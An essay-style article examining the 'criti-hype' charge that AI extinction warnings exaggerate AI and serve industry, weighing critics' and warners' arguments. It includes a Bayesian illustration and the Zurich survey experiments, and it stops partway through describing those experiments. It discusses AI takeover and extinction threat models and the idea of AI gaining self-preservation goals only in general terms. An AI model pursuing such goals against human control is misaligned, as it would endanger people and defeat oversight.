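# The "criti-hype" charge that AI extinction warnings inflate the technology

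## What "criti-hype" means and how the charge came to be made

Criti-hype is criticism that accepts the inflated claims of a technology's promoters and spreads them by presenting them as dangers. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021. Since 2023, critics of the AI industry have used the word or the idea against extinction warnings, public statements that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or nearly all people. Many people who issue these warnings work or have worked for companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The critics charge that the warnings exaggerate what AI can do, serve those companies, and distract from harms AI already causes. Whether the critics are right affects how much weight lawmakers, investors and the public should give the warnings, and different parts of the charge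 need different evidence.

### The word and its first targets

Vinsel introduced the term in an online essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes the definition as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was describing critics who accept claims by entrepreneurs and their publicists that self-driving cars, genetic engineering or AI will soon transform society, but replace the promised benefits with risks. In Vinsel's words, they "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes".

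The first targets included critics of social media who credited the platforms with near-total control over their users. The writer Cory Doctorow, whose work led Belshaw to the term, calls this supposed power a "mind-control ray" and complains that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling it to investors. Advertisers pay Zuckerberg's company, Meta, because they believe its software can change what people buy. A critic who says the software can make anybody do anything gives them another reason to pay, whether or not the claim is true.

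Vinsel was criticizing people outside the industry. Some were journalists, and others were university researchers who, from the 1990s on, had won grants to study the social and moral side of one "emerging technology" after another. These researchers often repeated the promoters' forecasts or made bigger ones. Vinsel returned to them in a 2024 essay, which the education scholar Neil Selwyn recounts in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*. Vinsel complains that academics who speak of injustice choose to study technologies that barely exist, when they could start from people's present suffering and ask what part technology plays in it. This choice earns them citations, book contracts and research money. Selwyn admits that he feels the temptation too, because emotion-detecting software for classrooms is a good subject for a critique even though hardly any school uses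 it.

Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, applied the term to campaigners against software said to read emotions or predict crime. A campaigner who objects only that such software is biased risks conceding that it works. Sharma wants campaigners to argue that it cannot work. Early uses of the term were therefore aimed mostly at critics, several of whom cared about present harms.

In Vinsel's account, the critic profits from the alarm and the vendor gets free publicity. When people applied the term to extinction warnings, they accused vendors of raising the alarm themselves. Vice's hosts made this shift in a podcast episode built around Vinsel's essay, suggesting that people tell you AI could ruin everyone "when they're selling something".

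Calling a warning criti-hype also implies that the claims it borrows from promoters are inflated. If the technology can do what its promoters say, the term does not apply. A critic who calls an extinction warning criti-hype therefore has to show that those claims are false, not just that the warning resembles sales material.

### The statement of May 2023

The warning that drew most of the criticism is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that the San Francisco nonprofit released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories call for the world to make reducing the danger that AI wipes out humanity "a global priority", and they class that danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest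 model. Executives of the major AI companies had not signed that letter, but they signed the new statement, which proposed no particular measure.

The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained in The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about specific risks and remedies, and that a list of thirty interventions would have diluted the message. As a result, the sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. Readers who came away with the exaggerated idea that the chatbots of 2023 were close to killing everyone did not get it from the text, though they may well have got it from the headlines.

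More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic near the top. It also listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. By October 2024 the list had roughly 690 names. An approximate hand count by job title puts academics at 57 per cent, staff of large AI companies at 20 per cent and people from other businesses at 10 per cent, with the rest made up of politicians, officials, nonprofit staff, journalists and a few artists. Some signatories fit two groups, such as Samuel Bowman, who signed for both New York University and Anthropic, and Elad Hazan, who signed for both Princeton and Google DeepMind.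 Among the academics, Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, counted more than 100 professors of AI. Others teach philosophy, physics, law or medicine and have no obvious stake in an AI company.

According to The New York Times, the statement went first to a few prominent experts, among them Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then reached the companies, where some employees added their names. That order counts somewhat against the idea that the companies organised the warning, but it does not show who paid for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cites the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who found the center's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to the executives' calls for regulation. The center did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about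 its funders.

### The critics of 2023

A version of the charge appeared in March 2023, before the statement, when Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, wrote that "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI" is good marketing for a chief executive like Altman. When the statement came out, the Los Angeles Times recalled that Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation and then gained a say in how legislators wrote the laws. This second argument is about lawmakers rather than the customers and investors Merchant had in mind, and a company could gain with one audience while losing with the other.

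Other critics reacted within hours, and they disagreed about whether the signatories were acting in bad faith. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use, bias and the pollution of the information ecosystem. Goudarzi (2023), who quoted the tweet in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why anyone would keep releasing and improving a technology they feared so much. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who cry "hold me back!" to look dangerous without having to fight, but he wrote in an email to Popular Science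 that most of them "mean well".

In June, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which concluded by calling fearmongering about existential risks "not constructive" (quoted in Price and Connelly 2023, *Nature and the Machines*). Someone could hold this view about priorities while thinking the signatories honest and the risk real, if they also believed that talking about the risk crowds out action on present harms.

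Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went much further in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in February 2024. They begin with the harm AI products already do: wrongful arrests, wider surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They then attack the premise of the warnings, arguing that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce fluent text without understanding it and cannot reason, which makes each one in effect an enormous Magic 8 Ball. They dismiss reports of emerging intelligence, such as Microsoft's paper on "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, as junk science that "doomers" cite in support of a fantasy.

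Their version of the charge depends more on facts about AI systems than any other from this period, so it is the easiest to check and the quickest to go out of date. They describe the statement as co-signed by "hundreds of industry leaders", which does not fit the list well. About 140 of the 690 signatories worked at large AI companies, many of them as rank-and-file researchers.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and two co-authors made a more careful case on the day the statement came out, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They allow that recent progress may have raised the probability that some future AI system wipes out humanity, but deny that this makes the risk a global priority, a label they reserve for problems that are urgent as well as important. They put a dilemma to the signatories. If the signatories believe that existing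 systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to national governments, and the researchers should stop trying to make such systems safe and call for their elimination. If the signatories instead think runaway AI is some way off and needs a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, harms already under way deserve priority.

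The dilemma leaves out the view, which some signatories may hold, that the danger is years away and the defences will also take years to build. Climate policy rests on similar reasoning. But Lazar and colleagues also have a worry that does not depend on timing. They argue that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who used it to gain wealth and power. In their view, the executives who signed are now best placed to do this, and the rules these executives have proposed against rogue AI would entrench them.

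### The charge returns in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives, and the charge returned within days. Marx (2026) gives the most cynical version in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, whose title continues "So It Can Fill Its Pockets". According to the subtitle, stories of rogue AI agents win press coverage and impress potential investors, while the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies. Marx concludes that people should treat the industry's warnings with caution because its members are not the most trustworthy narrators of where the technology is heading.

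Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, has an equally cynical title but makes a different argument. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and others like him speak in good faith, but he argues that the fear has been part of the business from the start. It helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, and it still gives people a reason to build something they expect might kill them, which is that worse people will build it if conscientious people do not. "The risk is the justification," he writes. On his account, the belief can survive in the industry without anyone lying, because it gives its holders a reason to carry on and to raise money.

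Seymour also disputes the warnings on their merits. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. In his view, researchers speak of its "goals" because the word predicts its behaviour well in the circumstances they have tested, and the warners then treat those goals as real causes that could generate further ones, such as self-preservation. The distinction is fair, but it may not be enough to refute the warnings, since a chess program can win without wanting to. Whether a system that behaves as if it had a goal is dangerous depends on how reliably and capably it behaves that way, which researchers would have to test by experiment.

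Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, sets aside the dispute over the warnings' merits. Coxon had insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, replies that the risk and the rewards of a trillion-dollar share offering can both be real: "It can be both alarmist and advertising." He argues that the warning, "intentional or not", promotes the inference that a technology able to end civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as answering emails. In his own research on more than seventy television commercials for AI, however, he found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with the product organising book clubs and writing fan letters. Companies seem to prefer to present AI as helpful rather than deadly when they pay for airtime. If extinction talk works as advertising, its audience is more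 likely to be investors than the people watching those commercials.

A scholarly version of the charge followed in November. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) describe an inverted moral panic. In a classic moral panic, as sociologists use the term, newspapers and politicians stir up fear of a marginal group. Here, they argue, companies stir up fear of their own product, and proclaiming that it can destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power". They name company heads, chief scientists and major investors as the main proponents of catastrophic risk. That may be true of headlines, but not of the 2023 list, on which academics outnumber company staff by nearly three to one. Luccioni and LaCroix also blame well-meaning protesters, who treat "AI" as one autonomous thing and so confirm the companies' picture of it. This criticism is closer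 to Vinsel's original complaint than what most of the other critics say.

### Three claims and an inference

These critics object to the same warnings, often in the same terms, but they do not all make the same claims. The *inflation claim* is that the warnings exaggerate what AI can do or soon will do, or make the public overrate it. Hanna and Bender base their case on this claim, while Lazar and colleagues and Serazio argue without it. The *interest claim* is that the warnings serve AI companies by attracting investment or favourable regulation. The *distraction claim*, which is central to the *Nature* editorial, is that the warnings draw concern, money or lawmaking away from present harms. The *discounting inference* goes from "the warning serves the speaker" to "the warning should not be believed". Marx comes close to drawing this inference, but Serazio declines to draw it.

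One can accept any of the claims and reject the others. A warning can be true even if it enriches the person who gives it, or exaggerated even if it ruins their business. An honest, accurate warning that is bad for business could still take up time that a legislature might have spent on deepfakes.

The interest claim could be about the effect of the warnings or the motive behind them. Rising investment after a warning would show that the warning was profitable, but not that anyone issued it for that reason. To show that the warnings are a deliberate tactic, a critic needs evidence of what company leaders privately believe, such as internal documents or reports from former employees that nobody at the office took the danger seriously. Lazar and colleagues propose looking at whether executives shut down their data centres, but that test can't establish the motive on its own. An insincere executive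 would keep building, and so would a sincere one who reasons as Seymour describes and expects a rival to do worse.

| Claim | What should happen if it is true | What should happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Abilities that the warners forecast arrive late or never. People who read a warning come to rate AI as more capable than tests show it to be. | Forecast abilities arrive on time or early. Readers become more worried without overrating the systems. |
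| Interest | Investors put in more money after warnings. Companies that warn seek rules that burden rivals more than themselves, and give up little. | Investors ignore warnings or take fright. Companies that warn accept rules, delays or lost sales that cost them dearly. |
| Distraction | Press coverage, funding and laws on present harms shrink or stall as talk of extinction grows. | They hold steady or grow alongside it. |
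| Discounting inference (sound or unsound) | Alarm follows the money: people with no stake in AI companies, or who gave theirs up, see much less danger. | People with no stake see about as much danger as insiders do. |

Some of these observations are weaker than they look. If laws on present harms multiplied after 2023, that would be evidence against distraction but not proof, because legislators might have passed even more had nobody mentioned extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps of this kind, each of which could fail.

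One difficulty with the inflation claim is what Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls "deep hype". Ordinary hype concerns the next few years and collapses when the product disappoints, whereas deep hype places the transformation in an undefined future, where nobody can check it, and so keeps attracting attention and investment for much longer. Extinction warnings are open to the same suspicion. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10 per cent will not look wrong if everyone is alive in year eleven. Outsiders can still check the warners' predictions about which abilities AI would have by a given year and how it would misbehave.

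## Whether a speaker's interests count against a warning

Most people cannot check predictions of AI-caused extinction themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust whoever makes them. Critics who point to a forecaster's salary or shares can help people make that decision. But the critics are mistaken if they conclude from the salary or shares that the danger is not real.

### Where a claim comes from and whether it is true

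The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from, when its origin does not settle whether it is true. Suppose a landlord who would be glad to see the tenants move out tells them that the boiler might explode. The landlord's wishes have no effect on whether the boiler is safe, and an engineer can find out by inspecting it.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky raise this objection in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years. They call some AI executives two-faced and concede that executives may exploit talk of danger to promote their products. But if we found out whether such talk raises money, we would learn at most how far to trust the executives,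 not how a machine more intelligent than people would behave.

This is logically correct, but readers often have only the speaker's word, and then the motive matters. Testimony is evidence because people are more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. It is weaker evidence if they would gain by giving it whether or not it was true, so the tenants would be sensible to wait for the engineer.

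A speaker's motive matters less when listeners can check the speaker's reasons or evidence. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a reply to a critic who thought the worriers looked like cranks, argues that "argument screens off evidence from authority". Once someone has explained why they expect aliens to land in Greenland, listeners can judge the reasons and ignore whether the person looks odd. Similarly, a company's profits matter less when its researchers publish an experiment that others can repeat than when they describe an unreleased model that nobody outside the company can examine.

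Extinction warnings usually mix firsthand reports with speculation. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Jacob Coxon's forecast but also objects to attacks on Coxon's character. Marcus writes that Coxon, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, could presumably report what many people there believe, but that other parts of the warning were speculative or outside Coxon's expertise.

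### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how much a motive can take away. The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a reader starts out 5 per cent confident that the risk from AI is high, and thinks insiders would warn the public with probability 0.8 if the risk were high and 0.1 if it were low. Out of 1,000 such situations, the risk is high in 50 and low in 950. Insiders warn in 40 of the 50 and in 95 of the 950. The risk is therefore high in 40 of the 135 situations with a warning, so a reader who hears one should become about 30 per cent confident that the risk is high.

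Now suppose warnings attract investors, so that insiders would warn with probability 0.6 even if the risk were low. They still warn in 40 of the high-risk situations, but also in 570 of the low-risk ones. The risk is high in only 40 of the 610 situations where they warn, so a warning raises the reader's confidence that the risk is high to only about 7 per cent.

The two cases differ in their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing the warning if the risk is high divided by the probability of hearing it if the risk is low. The ratio was 8 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. If insiders would warn with probability 0.8 whatever the risk, the ratio would be 1 and the reader's estimate would stay at 5 per cent. So self-interest can make a warning worthless as evidence. To lower the estimate below 5 per cent, a critic would have to show that insiders are *more* likely to warn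 when the risk is low than when it is high, which is a much stranger claim than that they benefit from warning.

The initial 5 per cent also needs a justification. A reader who thinks it should be one in a million needs a reason that concerns AI itself, not anyone's salary.

A second warning can make up for the evidential weight the first one lost because of the speaker's interests. If someone with no stake examines the question independently and also warns, the reader should go from 7 per cent to about 36 per cent, using the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. If the second person is only repeating the first, the reader should stay at 7 per cent. A long list of signatures can therefore be much weaker evidence than the same number of independent warnings.

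### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics often combine the charge of self-interest with the claim that the warnings distract from present harms. The *Nature* editorial of June 2023, for example, compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

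*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a January 2025 paper by Torben Swoboda and six co-authors, most of them philosophers, sets out the distraction argument formally. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 letter that asked for a pause. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's objections to the argument rather than simply trust its verdict.

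In their version, the first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their bills on AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

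Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in one year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues know of no evidence that extinction talk caused this. They think it more likely that ChatGPT brought in the money and that the resulting boom made more people worry. This is plausible, but they do not test it, and the warnings could have added to the boom even if ChatGPT started it.

On the second effect, they reply that executives signed the 2023 statement alongside academics, politicians and others who do not share their interests. They attribute the executives' prominence to wealth and power, which have given business leaders a loud voice in other industries too. They also point out that fear of extinction strengthens the case for government regulation, so it would be an odd thing for executives to spread if they wanted to regulate themselves. That is a good answer to the charge about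 self-regulation, but it doesn't address the worry of Seth Lazar and co-authors that executives want government rules that would entrench them.

Swoboda and colleagues have thinner evidence for the third effect. They mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures made by the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024. They also cite a complaint to the US securities regulator alleging that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff reporting safety risks to the authorities. But Pichai was responding to a scandal, so his comment doesn't show which subjects a company raises by choice. And a company can silence its staff about particular faults while its chief executive speaks in general terms about the end of the world. They argue more convincingly that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation.

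They cite California as evidence against the fourth effect, since Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills there on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They add that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians can address present harms while others talk of extinction, though they might have done more without it.

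Taken literally, the first premise fails if any one of the four effects is missing, but a critic can drop that effect and argue from the rest, so the second premise matters more. Swoboda and colleagues object that attention is not always zero-sum, since people who start thinking about one danger of AI may start noticing others. They admit that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias may want to spend effort on cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider useless. They conclude that the claims in the distraction argument are "largely unsupported", and their evidence supports little more than that.

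Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave a better version of the critics' case than the formal one. He told VentureBeat the day after the 2023 statement came out that worry is "in infinite supply" but research funding and attention are limited. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Undark that year, noted that the signatories had themselves called for a "priority", which implies putting one thing ahead of others. If Riedl is right, survey experiments that measure worry can't settle the question, and the evidence has to come from budgets, press coverage and laws.

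Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement, interprets the distraction argument as a request to keep quiet. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he replies that nobody asks campaigners to stop discussing climate change for fear of harming the discussion of child labour. He would understand the request if its proponents had a strong argument that AI catastrophe is impossible. That is the right condition, because the distraction argument is about the effects of the warnings. Even if it is sound, the risk could be as large as the signatories think.

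### "Big bang, low bar"

Answering *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks for this reason. Price holds that because wrongly dismissing a danger to eight billion people would do so much harm, the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss it. *Nature*'s editors had not assembled the expertise to meet that burden, and Price calls their dismissal of the danger "little short of reckless".

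Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, argued for hours the evening before the launch that the cold made it too dangerous to fly. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had told investigators it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit, with about one serious accident in ten million flights.

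Price draws some rules for novel risks from such cases. People should listen to experts, expect them to bring unwelcome news, and ignore attacks on their character unless the attack "bears on the credibility of the advice". The *criti-hype* charge falls under that exception. The *Challenger* engineers had nothing to gain by stopping the launch, and were annoying their employer and its biggest customer. Critics say that AI warnings please the speaker's employer, so Price's example can't show that we should trust a warning that serves the speaker's interests.

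Price's principle still applies after a warning is discounted for the speaker's interests. In the illustrative calculation, a critic who proved that insiders would warn whatever the risk would return the reader to 5 per cent confidence that the risk is high, which is still too much to ignore a possible extinction. To lower that confidence enough to justify ignoring the risk, a critic has to argue about AI itself. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do this in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, arguing that AI depends on people for its power plants, chips and cables, so it could not do without us until the whole economy ran itself, and that people would have many chances to intervene before then.

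One objection to a low bar is that any sufficiently frightening claim can clear it. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger promises you an enormous reward in another world if you hand over your wallet. You think this is almost impossible, but the mugger can always name a bigger reward to make up for your doubt. Richards and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI, using Pascal's original wager on the existence of God. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes it more important than every smaller problem. They point out that governments don't reason this way about asteroids, and spend little on them because a large strike is so improbable.

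Price answers that any practical response to the mugger has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, which excludes muggers. He also argues that the objection doesn't apply to AI at present, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". Bengio makes the second argument too, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 per cent. At that probability, the argument doesn't depend on an infinite loss, since the expected toll in a population of eight billion is 400 million.

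The asteroid example may even help Price. Spending little more on asteroids is reasonable because astronomers have searched for the large ones and can say roughly how unlikely a strike is, but nobody has done the equivalent for AI.

Both answers depend on whose probability estimates they use. Price's come from a 2021 survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website used by many people who work on AI risk. Bengio's come from a much larger poll, but the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich thought many of the questions assumed the "AI-doomer" point of view. Critics who distrust the people giving the warnings will distrust these figures too, though surveys of researchers with no stake in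 the answer could reassure them.

Clearing the low bar also doesn't determine how much to do about a risk. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction to continue and deny only that it should be a global priority. Price wants a community that works on present and future risks together. In practice, they disagree mainly about how much to spend on extinction research.

### What the warners reply, and how critics answer

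Researchers who issue the warnings most often answer the charge of self-interest by saying that the worry is older than the companies. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony posted on openparliament.ca, that the "corporate PR stunt" theory is "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, though he said company heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. A New Scientist column, reproduced on Readly as *Facing ai extinction* (2023), traces the worry to Alan Turing, who expected machines to take control. MIRI's 2017 reply to Cegłowski lists ten scientists who by then took the problem seriously, including Stuart Russell, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton.

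This rules out the idea that today's companies invented the worry to sell chatbots, but it doesn't show that the worry was ever free of commercial interest. MIRI's list places four of the ten at companies, and Hinton, whom it places at the University of Toronto, was also working for Google. In Jacobin, Richard Seymour argues that the fear was part of the reason for founding OpenAI, so its age only shows that it came before the revenue. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, adds that the industry has exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. Ball also thinks its leaders have promoted a myth of super-smart men whose inventions most people cannot understand, so successfully that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves".

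Soares and Yudkowsky say they met Sam Altman and Elon Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI and told them the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Dario Amodei against making AI systems ever larger. If so, the same fear led some people to start companies and others to try to stop them, and Seymour's explanation covers only the first group.

The second common reply is that many of the people who warn have nothing to gain. Soares and Yudkowsky name academics, members of Congress, the late Pope and Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission put the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 15 per cent. In Business Today's *The people who control AI are oligarchs* (2025), Hinton says that people who take a company's money cannot help being influenced by its interests. He also calls it a myth that he resigned from Google in protest in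 2023. At 75, he could no longer program well, and leaving made it easier to speak freely.

Critics answer that people want things other than money. Calo thinks that most signatories are sincere but that the warnings raise "the status of the people closest to AI", whoever employs them. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, spoke of Hinton's "autumn-years redemption tour" and complained that he had been absent years earlier, when colleagues such as Timnit Gebru took real risks to oppose Google. Her criticism of his record has little to do with whether he is right.

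Ball makes a more useful objection, that journalists assumed the people who build the technology must know best and barely asked where their estimates came from. Khan and the Pope have no stake, but they aren't experts on AI either, and presumably formed their views by listening to people who are. In the calculation, their warnings may therefore only repeat those of the experts. Hinton and Bengio can't be dismissed in this way, because they know the technology as well as anyone.

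The third reply compares AI with other industries. Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the risks of their products. Bengio cites the fossil fuel companies and the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. If companies usually play down the dangers of their products, a company that advertises them is acting against its interest, and its warning should count for more.

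There is some evidence that AI companies play down the risks of their products, as companies usually do. Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks* (2025) reports that Hinton thinks many people in the big companies are "downplaying the risk publicly", and that he praises Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as an exception. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that the arrival of human-level AI did not worry him at all, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In his 2023 testimony to Congress he spoke of privacy, disinformation and the economy but, as Soares and Yudkowsky point out, left that threat out. This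 counts against the view that Altman uses extinction to influence lawmakers, since he was addressing them directly.

Critics reply that AI differs from cigarettes because being deadlier doesn't make a cigarette more appealing, whereas being dangerous makes a machine sound capable. Serazio thinks this sways investors, who would expect the most valuable companies in history to be selling the most powerful technology in history. Calo makes the same argument about customers, who fear being left behind, and governments, which fear being overtaken by China.

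Calo has another explanation for why a company might prefer to warn about extinction rather than other dangers. Correcting bias or replacing lost jobs would be expensive, while "mitigating the risk of extinction" might take only a few white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. Whether Calo is right depends on what the company asks for. A company that wants more safety research gives up little, but one that accepted a halt to its most advanced work would be in much the same position as an oil company that agreed to leave its oil in the ground.

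The critics' answer also makes their position harder to test. They can say that a start-up warns because it needs investors, and that an established firm reassures because it has products to protect. If whatever an executive says counts as marketing, executives' statements aren't evidence for anything, including the theory that the warnings are a sales tactic. Soares and Yudkowsky would be content with that, since they want people to study the machines instead of the executives.

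### Everyone has an incentive

Dietterich applied the test of incentives more evenly than most. In the same VentureBeat article, he noted that organisations such as MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety get their money by convincing donors that the danger is real, though he did not question their sincerity. "By the same token", he said, researchers "like me" get theirs by convincing governments and companies that better AI will benefit science, medicine, business and defence.

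Several of those who reject the warnings have more direct interests. Nick Clegg, who said that AI's current problems deserve our full attention, was Meta's president of global affairs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, is a vice president at Google. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Soares and Yudkowsky's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and begin by saying that their own critics accuse them of work that "will destroy the world". They would have to give up that work if the accusation were true, so they have a strong reason to find it false.

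Those who warn about extinction are not always careful to avoid the genetic fallacy either. Bengio writes that opponents of regulation often have a financial or personal interest in speeding AI up. The New Scientist columnist thinks colleagues play down the danger mainly for "cultural and historical" reasons. On the other side, Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* traces the worry to circles of self-described rational thinkers in the early 2000s. These claims may all be true and may help explain why people believe what they do, but a belief can be correct even if it spread through a subculture or suits a lobbyist.

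Applying the test to everyone weakens claims on both sides, though by different amounts. It counts most against a chief executive looking for investors, whether the executive warns or reassures. It counts less against a professor whose grants would continue either way, and very little against an argument or experiment that outsiders can check.

The two sides disagree about more than each other's motives, which leaves plenty to check. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about extinction and compared them in pairs. The two sides seldom disagreed about present facts, and differed mainly over forecasts and over what would cause what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree on the current state of the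 technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers only the reasons that guests gave in public, which may not be their real ones. But outsiders can measure how AI's abilities grow, regardless of who pays LeCun and Yampolskiy.

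## Survey experiments on what extinction warnings do to public opinion

Hearing an extinction warning would make people overrate AI if the inflation claim is right, and care less about present harms if the distraction claim is right. Researchers can test both predictions by randomly assigning people to see either a warning or something else, then comparing the two groups' answers.

### The Zurich experiments

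Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people to test how extinction warnings affect public opinion. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

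Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each study had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in how sensationally they were written.

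Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits on up to three scales:

- *Capability*: how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome.
- *Likelihood*: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- *Impact*: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1 used only the capability scale. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that its question mixed up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be, so in Study 2 they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In Study 3 they used all three scales.

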